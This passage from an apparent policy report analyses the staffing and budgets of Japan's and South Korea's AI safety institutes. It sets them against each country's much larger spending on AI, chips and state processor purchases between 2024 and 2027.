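The count of 31 comes from the Cabinet Office, which used it in a presentation early in the year and again in April, so it may have been somewhat out of date by April. The people J-AISI shares with IPA and with RIKEN, another state research institute, hold two posts. None of these figures is in full-time equivalents, so J-AISI's working capacity was probably below that of 30 full-time staff.

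Akiko Murakami, the director of the Japan AI Safety Institute, is also group chief data officer at SOMPO Holdings, an insurance company, according to the institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). This July overview also lists three deputy directors, one of whom runs the secretariat.

The overview shows that J-AISI has reorganised. In March the secretariat had six teams, for planning, frameworks, technology, security, standards and the use of AI. By July it had three groups, for strategy and planning, evaluation research, and safety verification. Two of the three groups now have evaluation or verification in their names, which suits the move from writing guides to testing systems. The overview gives no headcount, so the latest known figure is about 30 people, from March.

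The government is trying to expand J-AISI in two ways. The first is to borrow officials. In mid-February 2026, the Cabinet Office began asking ministries for secondees, and by April it was seeking 13, a number still under discussion:

- five to write safety guides for fields such as healthcare, robotics, finance and education, and to work on data quality and certification
- three for AI security and national security
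- three for management, including planning, accounts, contracts and hiring
- one to work with institutes abroad
- one to study how people use AI, including improper uses

The Cabinet Office wanted mid-ranking officials to arrive between April and July 2026 and stay for one to two years. If all 13 came and nobody left, J-AISI would have 44 people, 16 short of its target of 60. The first of them would be due to return to their ministries in 2027, before the deadline for reaching 100. Secondees can therefore help J-AISI grow quickly, but it would have to keep replacing them to stay the same size.

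The second way is to hire researchers and engineers directly, but pay is an obstacle. In its latest annual report, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) said recruitment was difficult because AI specialists are scarce and civil service rules restrict what it can offer. IPA isn't a ministry, so it has some room to set different terms. Early in 2026, the Cabinet Office planned for METI and IPA to change IPA's pay system so that J-AISI could offer higher and more flexible salaries.

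The target of 200 staff is much less definite than the others because it has no date or budget so far. Prime Minister Takaichi told her ministers on 19 December 2025 to aim for an institute of that size, comparable to Britain's, and to bring in people from every ministry, industry and academia. The ruling party's digital policy group had urged the government to aim for 60. The April roadmap adopts 60 for the first year and 100 by the third, but sets no later target.

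The roadmap also links staff to particular work. J-AISI is to build its evaluation environment in fiscal 2026 and run more evaluations afterwards, including tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A staff shortage would therefore delay the testing, even if the contractors delivered their tools on time.

### J-AISI's share of AI and chip spending

The closest comparison for J-AISI's funding is the total for AI measures in the same supplementary budget. Japan's Cabinet Office puts these totals at 165.3 billion yen ($1.1 billion) for fiscal 2024 and 438.0 billion yen ($2.8 billion) for fiscal 2025. The table also includes two wider comparisons, with METI's support for chips and AI and with this year's research support for Rapidus.

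| J-AISI's money compared with | J-AISI, billion yen | Other spending, billion yen | J-AISI as a share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI measures, fiscal 2024 supplementary budget | 0.38 | 165.3 | 0.2% | 435 to 1 |
| AI measures, fiscal 2025 supplementary budget | 8.8 | 438.0 | 2.0% | 50 to 1 |
| METI's chip and AI support, winter 2024–25 | 0.38 | about 1,850 | 0.02% | about 4,900 to 1 |
| METI's chip and AI support, winter 2025–26 | 8.8 | about 1,500 | 0.6% | about 170 to 1 |
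| Research support for Rapidus, fiscal 2026 | 8.8 | 631.5 | 1.4% | 72 to 1 |

Each share is J-AISI's money divided by the other spending. For fiscal 2025, 8.8 divided by 438.0 is 2.0%. The ratio is the other spending divided by J-AISI's money.

By the first measure, J-AISI's share rose almost ninefold in a year, because its funding grew 23-fold while funding for all AI measures grew about 2.6-fold. The 2.0% still overstates its share, partly because AIST receives some of the money and partly because the calculation includes only the kind of budget that funds J-AISI.

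Together, each supplementary budget and the initial budget that followed it provided about 362 billion yen ($2.3 billion) for AI in the winter of 2024–25 and 941 billion yen ($6.0 billion) a year later. The Cabinet Office lists no separate amount for J-AISI in either initial budget. J-AISI's separately listed funding rose from about 0.1% to 0.9% of these combined totals.

The METI rows also combine each winter's two budgets, and they include the factory and chip research subsidies that the AI totals mostly leave out. They are the better measure of how much Japan spends on building up the industry for each yen that goes to J-AISI. For the most recent winter, that amount is about 170 yen. The previous winter's ratio was much higher, about 4,900 to 1, mostly because J-AISI had so little money at the time.

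The Rapidus row is a looser comparison because it sets a supplementary budget for a public institute against a maximum award to one company. The award covers a fiscal year within the period of J-AISI's projects. The maximum for that one year of research support is 72 times J-AISI's largest budget so far.

All these ratios leave out salaries that IPA, RIKEN or the ministries pay for people working at J-AISI. If those salaries were 15 million yen ($96,000) a year for each of 30 people, a deliberately high guess, they would total 450 million yen ($2.9 million). That would more than double J-AISI's funding for the earlier year but add only about 5% to the 8.8 billion yen, so the more recent ratios are much more reliable than the earlier ones.

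### Is the safety money regular or one-off?

Nearly all of Japan's identified funding for AI governance now comes from supplementary budgets. The Cabinet Office uses "governance" as a heading for work that makes AI more trustworthy. The heading covers J-AISI, research on making models transparent, measures against false information online and some international aid.

| Budget | All AI measures, billion yen | Governance, billion yen | Governance share |
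|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 initial | 196.9 | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| Fiscal 2025 supplementary | 438.0 | 24.0 | 5.5% |
| Fiscal 2026 initial | 502.7 | 1.1 | 0.2% |

The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 and the initial budget for fiscal 2026 passed through the government in the same winter. Together they gave 25.1 billion yen ($161 million) to governance, 96% of it from the supplementary budget. The supplementary budget provided only 47% of the money for all AI measures. AI development also depends on supplementary money, but much less than governance does.

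The categories changed between the first row and the other two. For fiscal 2025, the heading was "AI safety and security", and Japan's Cabinet Office put about 820 million yen ($5.3 million) of education ministry research on transparent generative AI under innovation. A year later, this research was under governance. Counting it there for fiscal 2025 as well raises that year's figure to about 1.4 billion yen ($9 million), or 0.7% of the total. Regular funding for governance therefore probably fell slightly between the two years, although the table seems to show that it nearly doubled.

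The 24.0 billion yen ($154 million) in the supplementary budget breaks down roughly as follows.

| Item | Billion yen | Million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| J-AISI and safety rules for physical AI | 8.8 | 56 |
| Help for Southeast Asian countries with AI rules, technology and training | up to 8.05 | 52 |
| Research on transparent and reliable generative AI | 4.69 | 30 |
| Technology against false information online | up to 2.4 | 15 |
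| Support for the Hiroshima AI Process, an international agreement on AI | 0.04 | 0.3 |

The Cabinet Office shows the first item only as part of a 34.1 billion yen ($219 million) line that also covers projects such as AI for regional banks and shipyards. Replacing that line with 8.8 billion yen and counting the other items in full gives 23.98 billion yen. This matches the official total almost exactly, which suggests that the 8.8 billion yen covers both J-AISI's project and the robot project. Together, the two projects account for about 37% of governance money in that budget.

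Some testing work falls outside the governance heading. The communications ministry received 38.3 billion yen ($246 million) for a project that combines data for developing trustworthy AI with a platform for evaluating it. The Cabinet Office counts this project under "building AI", along with a method for assessing the safety of self-driving cars. The 5.5% share therefore understates what Japan spends on testing AI in the broad sense. This money is also supplementary, so it doesn't make the funding any more regular.

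The budget requests from August 2025 show how safety funding moved into the supplementary budget. Japan's Cabinet Office reported requests of 3.6 billion yen ($23 million) in the initial fiscal 2026 budget to ensure that AI is used appropriately. They included 680 million yen ($4.4 million) for a new project for J-AISI and its partners to help make AI agents secure. The education ministry asked for 2.79 billion yen ($18 million) for its research on generative AI.

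The supplementary budget came first, in the autumn. It gave J-AISI and AIST the 8.8 billion yen, with work on agents among the main items, and gave the education ministry's research 4.69 billion yen ($30 million). In the initial budget, which Japan's Cabinet Office published later, the J-AISI project no longer appeared by name and funding for the education ministry's research had fallen to about 800 million yen ($5 million). Both fields received far more than they had asked for, but almost all of it was supplementary funding that parliament would have to approve again. METI described the J-AISI project as bringing forward plans to strengthen the institute.

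Supplementary funding can recur. J-AISI has received it two years in a row, and Japan built up much of its chip industry support in the same way. Chip subsidies have since moved into the initial budget, backed by dedicated bonds, but J-AISI's money has not. If the government strictly follows Takaichi's plan to limit supplementary budgets to urgent needs, J-AISI will need a place in the initial budget to keep anything like its present funding.

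An institute can stop commissioning tools when a grant ends, but it can't easily hire specialists for a job with fifteen months of funding. If each person cost 20 million yen ($128,000) a year, a hundred staff would cost 2 billion yen ($12.8 million), nearly twice the whole governance category in the fiscal 2026 initial budget. J-AISI would also have to pay for computing power and contractors.

The government recognised this problem in April. The Cabinet Office planned to study that spring how it and METI could fund J-AISI steadily, including by changing the law to make the Cabinet Office one of the institute's supervisors. As of December 2026, no figure for J-AISI is known from the fiscal 2027 budget requests. Its current projects end in March 2027, so the draft budget for fiscal 2027 should show whether the government has found regular funding or is relying on another supplementary budget.

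## Budget records: South Korea's chip, AI and computing packages

South Korea supports its chipmakers mainly with cheap loans and tax credits, whereas Japan relies on subsidies and commissioned research. South Korea's AI support comes mostly from the ordinary budget and is growing fast, from 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) in 2026 to about 16.5 trillion won ($11.2 billion) in the government's proposal for 2027. The chip packages have larger headline totals, but the state gives away only a small part of this money.

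Dollar figures for South Korea need some caution because the won swung widely in 2026. A conversion in *Seoul Bets Big* (2026), a July note from the law firm Foley, implies a rate of about 1,544 won to the dollar. By December the rate was about 1,328, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). At the single rate of 1,474 won, amounts for 2027 are about 10% lower in dollars than at the December rate.

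### The chip packages of 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 the government announced a 26 trillion won ($17.6 billion) package for the chip industry. It chose tax support and loans over direct subsidies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Announces 'Comprehensive Support Plan for Semiconductor Ecosystem'*. About 70% of the total was finance, which Argus Media's *S Korea to invest $19bn to support semiconductor sector* divides into 17 trillion won ($11.5 billion) of loans and a 1.1 trillion won ($750 million) investment fund for the wider chip industry. That leaves about 7.9 trillion won ($5.4 billion) for everything else, such as infrastructure, research and training.

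The state-owned Korea Development Bank makes the loans, which cost the state much less than their face value. Asia Business Daily's *18 Trillion KRW Financial Package to Boost K-Semiconductor Launches Next Month* reported that borrowers would pay interest rates up to 1.5 percentage points lower than usual. If companies borrowed the full 17 trillion won at the largest discount, they would save about 255 billion won ($173 million) a year. The government also planned to put up to 2 trillion won ($1.4 billion) of new capital into the bank by 2027. The bank can lend several times the capital it receives, and it remains state-owned.

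The package also extended tax credits for chip investment by three years (The Korea Times, *$12.2 bil. in loans to be available*, 2024). The cost of these credits is hard to estimate because it depends on how much companies invest and whether they earn enough profit to owe tax, but they could be the largest form of support. A 2025 law raised the credit for large chipmakers to 20% of what they spend on qualifying equipment. A company that spends 10 trillion won on it can cut its tax bill by up to 2 trillion won ($1.4 billion), as much as the planned capital for the bank.

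Critics said the package mainly helped large conglomerates. Yoon Suk Yeol, then president, replied that more than 70% of the beneficiaries would be small and medium-sized companies, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea unveils W26tr support program for chip industry*. He also argued that tax credits lead companies to invest and hire more, which eventually raises tax revenue. The 70% figure is a share of companies, so it doesn't show who receives most of the money, and a tax credit tied to investment gives the most to the companies that build the biggest factories.

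In April 2025 the government raised the package to 33 trillion won ($22.4 billion) and the loans within it from 17 to 20 trillion won ($13.6 billion), according to Reuters' *South Korea unveils $23 billion support package for chips*. The new total replaced the old one, so adding the two would count most of the money twice. Capital Brief's *South Korea boosts chip sector with $36 billion support package* gives $36 billion for the same 33 trillion won, probably because the Australian outlet used Australian dollars.

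The best guide to direct spending in the enlarged package is the government's plan to contribute more than 4 trillion won ($2.7 billion) from its budget by 2026, about 12% of the headline total. Some of the money pays for infrastructure that companies would otherwise have to build themselves. For example, the state would cover up to 70% of companies' costs for underground power lines, according to RCR Wireless' *Korea unveils massive $23.2B semiconductor support plan*.

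Budget spending on chips has since become more regular. A special law on semiconductors calls for a five-year plan from a committee under the president and a special account of about 2 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to KDI's *반도체산업, 위기에서 슈퍼사이클로* (2026), an issue of a state policy magazine. The government's 2027 proposal put the account at 2.6 trillion won ($1.8 billion). Japan has a similar account for chips and AI that is more than four times as large in dollars.

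### The National Growth Fund

The National Growth Fund is meant to provide 150 trillion won ($102 billion) over five years, starting in 2026. Half comes from a fund at the Korea Development Bank, which raises money by selling government-guaranteed bonds. Banks, pension funds and other investors are supposed to supply the remaining 75 trillion won ($51 billion).

The Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, set out in September 2025 how the fund would use the money:

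- 50 trillion won ($34 billion) in low-interest loans
- 50 trillion won ($34 billion) in loans and investment for infrastructure
- 35 trillion won ($24 billion) in investment through other funds
- 15 trillion won ($10 billion) in direct share purchases

None of these forms of funding is a grant, because the money is supposed to be recovered. The commission planned about 30 trillion won ($20 billion) for AI and 21 trillion won ($14 billion) for chips, together about a third of the total. Most of the rest goes to industries such as vehicles, biotechnology and batteries.

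The share for AI and chips is about 10 trillion won ($6.9 billion) a year if spread evenly. If half of that is state-backed, the public part is around 5 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Like other loans and investments, this money belongs on a separate line from the AI budget. The bank also makes the loans in the 33 trillion won chip package, and some lending could be counted in both totals.

### The 2026 AI budget

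The government proposed about 10.1 trillion won ($6.9 billion) for AI in 2026, and the National Assembly passed 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) across all ministries. This was roughly three times the 2025 amount, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). The science ministry (MSIT), which also oversees the host of the Korean AI safety institute, has slightly more than half of the total, judging by the growth rate the ministry later gave for 2027.

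The 2026 proposal includes about 2.3 trillion won ($1.6 billion) for research. Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* implies about 2.4 trillion won, because it describes the 4.1 trillion won proposed for 2027 as an increase of 69.1%. Parliament may have added money, or the government may have changed which projects it counts as AI. Either way, research is about a quarter of the AI budget, and buying processors costs nearly as much.

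### Buying processors

The government began buying processors on a large scale in 2025. In April it sought a supplementary budget with about 1.8 trillion won ($1.2 billion) for AI. In a joint paper, *국가 AI역량 강화방안 후속조치* (2025), its ministries set aside 1.46 trillion won ($990 million) for 10,000 advanced GPUs. The plan also included servers and software to run the GPUs together.

| Budget | Processors | Cost, trillion won | Cost per processor |
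|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 supplementary | 10,000 | 1.46 | 146 million won ($99,000) |
| 2026 proposal | 15,000 | about 2.1 | 140 million won ($95,000) |
| 2027 proposal | 10,000 | 3.85 | 385 million won ($261,000) |

The 2027 purchase costs more than two and a half times as much per processor because it is for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, a newer and more powerful generation. The number of processors is therefore a poor measure of the computing power the state is buying. The 2027 purchase includes fewer processors than the 2026 one but costs more than the other two purchases combined.

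Because buying takes time, the government also rented processors. The April 2025 paper includes a plan to rent 2,600 from private companies and gives the cost of these stopgap measures as 172.3 billion won ($117 million). Of these processors, 2,000 were for the project that became the national foundation-model competition. Renting those 2,000 cost 157.6 billion won ($107 million), or about 79 million won ($53,000) each, more than half the price of buying one in the same year.

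The ministries also planned the country's sixth national supercomputer, with 8,500 GPUs. They expected it to enter service in the first half of 2026, but 과학기술정보통신부's *K-문샷 추진전략* (2026), a science ministry strategy from early that year, moved the date to the second half. The strategy also promises at least 8,000 GPUs for scientific research. These will come from sources that include the supercomputer and the general purchases, so they are not an additional purchase.

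### The target of 260,000 processors

Companies are due to buy most of the 260,000 processors in South Korea's national target. Nvidia announced the figure in October 2025 and divided it among the government and four corporate groups:

- up to 50,000 for the government, through Korean cloud companies
- up to 50,000 each for Samsung, SK and Hyundai Motor
- about 60,000 for the internet company Naver

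The state's share is therefore at most 19%. MLex's summary of a science ministry briefing gives the 260,000 figure without this split and seems to place it in 2026. *The ₩10.1 Trillion AI Budget*, a weak source from the anonymous website kmoonshot.pages.dev, dates the target to 2030 and lists a smaller target of 52,000 for 2028. The 2030 date is more plausible. The 2025, 2026 and 2027 budgets plan purchases of 35,000 processors, or 43,500 with the supercomputer, so the state could reach 50,000 within a few years.

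### The computing centre and the national models

The National AI Computing Center is a joint venture, so the state doesn't pay for it alone. The April 2025 paper set out plans to found a special-purpose company that October, open the centre by 2027, and use Korean AI chips for as much as half of its processors by 2030. Two calls for bidders in 2025 drew no applicants, and the government then offered investors better terms. A consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's technology services company, bid in October and plans to open the centre in 2028.

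Construction of the centre was due to start in 2026, according to MLex. The consortium's plans total more than 2 trillion won ($1.4 billion), but much of that is private investment and loans. The state could also count the same processors twice, once under its purchases and once under the centre.

The national foundation-model project gives companies processors, data and help with hiring instead of paying them to build a model. The government chose five companies in 2025 and planned to drop the weaker ones over several rounds of evaluation, giving those that remained more computing power. The companies release their models openly, and the government hopes that one model will rank among the world's ten best. Much of the support consists of processors that the state has bought or rented, so adding its value to the cost of those processors would count the same money twice.

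서 (2026) reports in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* that critics of the competition argued that choosing a winner takes too long and that the early rounds spread processors across too many companies to keep up with the leading foreign models. The government therefore plans a separate project to build a model that can compete with them. It is likely to combine this project with the competition after the third evaluation, due in early 2027.

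### The 2027 budget

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. It totals 825 trillion won ($560 billion), 4.1 trillion won more than the government proposed, according to Oh (2026) in *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living*. Science ministry spending on AI stayed at 9.4 trillion won ($6.4 billion), 김 (2026) reported the next day in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*.

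The proposal, which 서 covers in detail, divided the ministry's AI money into four parts.

| Purpose | Trillion won | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI models and technology | 5.594 | 3.8 |
| AI services and their use | 1.861 | 1.3 |
| Education, international projects and wider access | 1.171 | 0.8 |
| Data centres, physical AI and AI chips | 0.796 | 0.5 |
| Total | 9.421 | 6.4 |

The first part includes the 3.85 trillion won ($2.6 billion) for 10,000 processors, 800 billion won ($540 million) for training data and 25 billion won ($17 million) to attract researchers. These total 4.675 trillion won. *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026) gives 4.6 trillion won ($3.1 billion) for the same purposes in the final budget. The difference may only be rounding, since the AI total didn't change.

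One of the larger services is a free AI chatbot for the whole population. Its budget of 250 billion won ($170 million) includes rent for about 2,000 processors, which the ministry expects to be enough for ten million users a day. The draft budget allocates 27.4 billion won to AI safety and trust, about a ninth of the chatbot's funding and 0.3% of the ministry's AI spending.

The AI proposal comes to about 16.5 trillion won ($11.2 billion) across all ministries, according to Money Today, which puts the science ministry's share at 57%. *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding* (Yoo, 2026) reports a 67% increase for the whole government, which supports that total, since 9.9 trillion won plus 67% is also 16.5 trillion won. Until the final total is known, the ministry's 9.4 trillion won is the safest figure to compare with the Korean institute's funding, because the institute falls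 under the same ministry.

The government proposed 4.1 trillion won ($2.8 billion) for AI research, and the final budget has 4.0 trillion won ($2.7 billion), according to *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정* (정, 2026). This money is also spread across several ministries and overlaps with the other AI totals, so adding it to the 9.4 or 16.5 trillion won would count some of it twice.

The government's largest single-year figure is 21.3 trillion won ($14.5 billion), which covers AI and three "mega-projects" in chips, physical AI and AI data centres. If this includes all 16.5 trillion won of AI spending, about 4.8 trillion won ($3.3 billion) remains for chips and infrastructure. Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) lists the 2.6 trillion won chip account, power lines, grid storage and water supply. It also lists new capital of 500 billion won ($340 million)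 for the state-controlled power company KEPCO and 250 billion won ($170 million) for the state water company. A strict count of aid to chipmakers would leave out most of this infrastructure, because the capital goes to state companies and the power and water will serve other customers too.

The name "three mega-projects" appears on four very different totals:

- 0.8 trillion won ($540 million) in the science ministry's AI budget for 2027
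- 5.8 trillion won ($3.9 billion) for research across all ministries in the 2027 proposal
- 21.3 trillion won ($14.5 billion) when the proposal combines the projects with all other AI spending
- 1,558 trillion won ($1.06 trillion) for the full plan that President Lee Jae Myung announced in June 2026

The last figure, from Theresia's *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (2026), is nearly twice the national budget for 2027. Companies are to provide much of the money. Foley puts corporate commitments for a new chip cluster in the southwest alone at about 800 trillion won ($543 billion).

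### Tax revenue from the chip boom

High chip profits are paying for much of the increase. The government expects tax revenue in 2027 to exceed the ten-year trend by 162.3 trillion won ($110 billion), and it proposed putting that sum into a new Future Fund (김, 2026, *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*). The first 45.4 trillion won ($31 billion) would go to young people, new industries, the regions and education. The rest would help reduce borrowing and provide a reserve for years when revenue falls.

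Despite the similar name, the Future Fund is separate from the National Growth Fund. The Future Fund spends tax revenue, while the National Growth Fund lends and invests money that it mostly has to raise. The science ministry's 2027 budget includes 8.3 trillion won ($5.6 billion) from the Future Fund for new industries and for training scientists and AI specialists. Some of that probably pays for the ministry's 9.4 trillion won of AI spending, so adding the two amounts would probably count some money twice.

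The main opposition party wanted to use the extra revenue to repay government debt, but accepted the fund after the government agreed to tighter limits. Ministers may now change the fund's planned spending by up to 20% without asking parliament, instead of the 30% they had proposed, according to The Korea Times. AI budgets that rely on the fund could therefore still change during 2027. A fall in chip profits would make it harder to keep AI spending at this level in later years.

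Researchers and companies have mostly objected to how the government divides the AI money. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants it to publish its processor allocation rules early and to reserve some processors for small companies and university laboratories. Kim Kee-eung, who heads a national AI research centre, fears that the effort to catch up with foreign models will leave too little for basic research.

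### The figures by year, form and status

Many of the amounts below overlap, so the table can't be added up. "Enacted" means that parliament has passed the budget.

| Year | Item | Trillion won | Billion dollars | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | First chip package | 26 | 17.6 | Mostly loans | Announced |
| 2024 | Loans in that package | 17 | 11.5 | Loans | Announced |
| 2024 | Investment fund in that package | 1.1 | 0.7 | Investment | Announced |
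| 2024–27 | New capital for the Korea Development Bank | up to 2 | 1.4 | Capital | Announced |
| From 2024 | Extended credits for chip investment | no total | no total | Tax credits | In force |
| 2025 | Enlarged chip package, replacing the first | 33 | 22.4 | Mostly loans | Announced |
| 2025 | Loans in the enlarged package | 20 | 13.6 | Loans | Announced |
| To 2026 | Budget money in the enlarged package | over 4 | 2.7 | Direct spending | Announced |
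| 2025 | 10,000 processors | 1.46 | 1.0 | State purchase | Budgeted |
| 2025 | Stopgap computing, including 2,600 rented processors | 0.17 | 0.1 | Mostly rental | Planned |
| 2026–30 | National Growth Fund | 150 | 102 | Loans and investment | Announced |
| 2026–30 | AI and chips in the National Growth Fund | about 51 | 35 | Loans and investment | Announced |
| 2026 | AI, all ministries | 10.1 | 6.9 | Mostly direct spending | Proposed |
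| 2026 | AI, all ministries | 9.9 | 6.7 | Mostly direct spending | Enacted |
| 2026 | AI research | 2.3 | 1.6 | Research funding | Proposed |
| 2026 | 15,000 processors | about 2.1 | 1.4 | State purchase | Proposed |
| 2027 | Mega-projects and AI, all ministries | 21.3 | 14.5 | Direct spending and capital | Proposed |
| 2027 | AI, all ministries | about 16.5 | 11.2 | Mostly direct spending | Proposed |
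| 2027 | Chip special account | 2.6 | 1.8 | Direct spending | Proposed |
| 2027 | 10,000 newer processors | 3.85 | 2.6 | State purchase | Proposed |
| 2027 | AI, science ministry | 9.4 | 6.4 | Mostly direct spending | Enacted |
| 2027 | Processors, data and talent, science ministry | 4.6 | 3.1 | Mostly state purchase | Enacted |
| 2027 | AI research | 4.1 | 2.8 | Research funding | Proposed |
| 2027 | AI research | 4.0 | 2.7 | Research funding | Enacted |
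| Multi-year | Full mega-project plan | 1,558 | 1,057 | Public and company investment | Announced |

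## Budget records: South Korea's AI Safety Institute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute (Korean AISI) has a budget of 8.9 billion won ($6.0 million) for 2026, less than a thousandth of what the government is spending on AI that year. Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker in the ruling Democratic Party, obtained the figure from the science ministry (MSIT) and the institute. 김 (2026) reported it in September in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*.

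The figure is easy to confuse with the 8.8 billion yen that Japan set aside for J-AISI and related robot research, which is worth about nine times as much. At the exchange rate that *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) used in November, the Korean institute's budget is $6.7 million.

### The institute's budget from 2024 to 2027

The 2026 budget is the only reported amount in the table below. The others are estimates.

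| Year | Billion won | Million dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.1–0.2 | Estimate for five weeks, without setup costs |
| 2025 | 5.3–8.9 | 3.6–6.0 | Estimate from planned staff numbers |
| 2026 | 8.9 | 6.0 | Reported budget |
| 2027 | 8.9–12.1 | 6.0–8.2 | Estimate from growth in the ministry's safety spending |

The 2024 estimate assumes that the eight people who opened the institute in late November each cost between 100 and 300 million won ($68,000–204,000) a year. Equipping the office would have cost extra.

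The 2025 estimate assumes a staff of 18 to 30 and about 300 million won per person. The per-person figure is the 2026 budget divided by the institute's goal of 30 people, so it includes computing and research projects as well as salaries. If the institute still has fewer than 30 people, its budget per person is larger, and the low end of the 2025 estimate should be higher.

The low estimate for 2027 assumes that the institute's budget doesn't increase. The high one assumes that it grows by 36%, the same rate as the ministry's proposed spending on AI safety and trust. 김 reported that the final budget left the ministry's AI total unchanged, but a change of a few billion won for safety wouldn't show up in such a large, rounded figure.

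The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, told 김 in November that it had requested a test facility for Korean companies to share. The facility would have its own computers and evaluation tools but no connection to outside networks, so a failed test couldn't damage other systems. If the government pays for it through the institute, the 2027 budget could easily exceed the estimate. The institute also plans to open a website early in 2027 where people can report harm from AI.

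More money could also come from a wider plan. The ministry was due to announce AI safety measures in December 2026, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

### Computing power for tests

According to Lee's data, the institute uses five GPU servers, two of them rented from a private cloud company. If each holds eight processors, a common arrangement, the institute has about 40. The government planned to buy 15,000 processors for general use in 2026 alone.

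Lee's office considers five servers too few to properly test the largest models, or models without safeguards. The tests are also becoming more expensive. Kim said the institute used to look mainly at how a model answered fixed questions, but it has to watch an AI agent work through a whole task with several tools. To judge the risk of a cyberattack, for example, testers need to see whether an agent can find a weakness, enter a system and reach its target. Such tests take longer, and the institute has to run them many times.

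The institute couldn't buy much more equipment on its present budget. One more eight-processor server would cost about 1.1 billion won ($760,000) at the price in the government's 2026 plan, an eighth of the institute's annual budget. The full 8.9 billion won would pay for only 23 of the 10,000 newer processors in the 2027 budget. Access to the state's processors would therefore help the institute more than a modest budget increase would.

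### Staff numbers

The government planned a small institute from the start. In October 2024, Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported that it would have ten people from its host institute, ETRI, some secondees from elsewhere, and about 20 new staff from 2025. The institute opened a month later with eight people from ETRI instead of ten.

| Date | People | Basis |
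|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 10 from ETRI, plus secondees | Plan for the opening |
| November 2024 | 8 from ETRI | Actual number at the opening |
| January 2025 | 18 | Plan |
| No date | about 30 | Goal |
| September 2026 | 7, of whom 6 do technical work | Actual number in the evaluation team only |

The institute's current staff total is uncertain because the latest count covers only the evaluation team, which has seven members, including one who works on law and standards. Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* shows three research sections (policy and international work, safety frameworks and evaluation, and basic research) and a support section. If the other two research sections are about as large as the evaluation team, the institute has about 21 researchers and perhaps 25 people in all. That is only a guess, but it would mean the institute has grown a great deal since it opened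 and is still short of 30 people.

The six evaluators reported for South Korea are hard to compare with the figures Lee's office gave for the United States (34) and Japan (31). The Japanese figure is J-AISI's whole staff, including planners and people who also hold a post elsewhere. The American figure is uncertain, since J-AISI put the US institute's staff at about 60 in March. Britain is a fairer comparison because both figures cover technical staff, of whom the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100.

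### Why the institute is short of people

People were already talking about a staff shortage on the opening day. Asia Business Daily linked the shortage to the institute's place inside ETRI and contrasted the institute with Britain's, which then had about 130 people and reportedly paid up to 200 million won ($136,000) a year. In 2026, Lee also said that the ETRI structure makes it harder to find specialists and to evaluate models independently. He wants to amend the AI Basic Act so the institute controls its own budget and hiring.

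Another part of the science ministry provides better evidence on pay. In July 2026 the ministry set up a unit to build AI services for the public, and it advertised 26 specialist posts. Eleven candidates passed, four of them withdrew, and the unit expected to appoint seven, according to *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진* (서, 2026). For 23 of the posts, the normal pay ceiling was below 100 million won ($68,000). AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned an average of about 107 million won ($72,000) in early 2025, and some at large companies earned 200 million won with bonuses.

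The unit hires civil servants, while ETRI is a research institute with its own staff, so the same pay ceilings may not apply. But both recruit from the same market, so the safety institute probably has trouble with pay as well. Paying 30 people 200 million won each would cost 6 billion won ($4.1 million), two thirds of its budget, and leave little for computing and research.

There may also be too few suitable people to hire. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the AI reliability company ThinkforBL, told 김 that South Korea has training programmes for AI, chip and security specialists but none for AI reliability. His company trains such people, so he has an interest in the matter. Kim Myung-joo thinks the work needs many kinds of expertise, since testing whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals is quite different from testing whether it makes teenagers addicted. He would rather have specialist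 companies evaluate AI in each field, with the institute's help, than have the institute do it all itself.

Pay and ETRI's rules could explain why the institute has struggled to reach 30 people, but not why the government set that target. The government studied the British, American and Japanese institutes before choosing it. Even with all 30 posts filled, the institute would have less than a quarter of the staff that Britain's had in 2024.

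### Safety spending outside the institute

The institute's budget is only part of South Korea's public spending on AI safety. The science ministry's budget line for AI safety and trust, which also pays for evaluation and red teaming, would rise by 36% to 27.4 billion won in 2027, according to 박. That implies about 20.1 billion won ($14 million) in 2026.

It isn't clear whether the 20.1 billion won includes the institute's 8.9 billion won. If it does, the ministry is spending about 11.2 billion won ($7.6 million) on safety outside the institute in 2026. Otherwise, it is spending the full 20.1 billion won outside the institute, for a combined total of 29 billion won ($20 million). Either way, the ministry spends more on AI safety and trust outside the institute than inside it.

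Some related work falls under other headings:

- The proposed 2027 AI budget includes technology to detect AI-assisted hacking and defend against it, as part of the 5.6 trillion won ($3.8 billion) for leading models and technology.
- Research against deepfake crime appears in an 854 billion won ($580 million) programme for balanced regional growth, together with research on disasters and illegal drugs.
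- The ministry's budget for responding to hacking equals 1.6% of its AI budget for 2026, according to 강 (2026), in *과기정통부, AI 예산 5조…해킹 대응 예산은 고작 1.6%*. That is roughly 80 billion won ($54 million).

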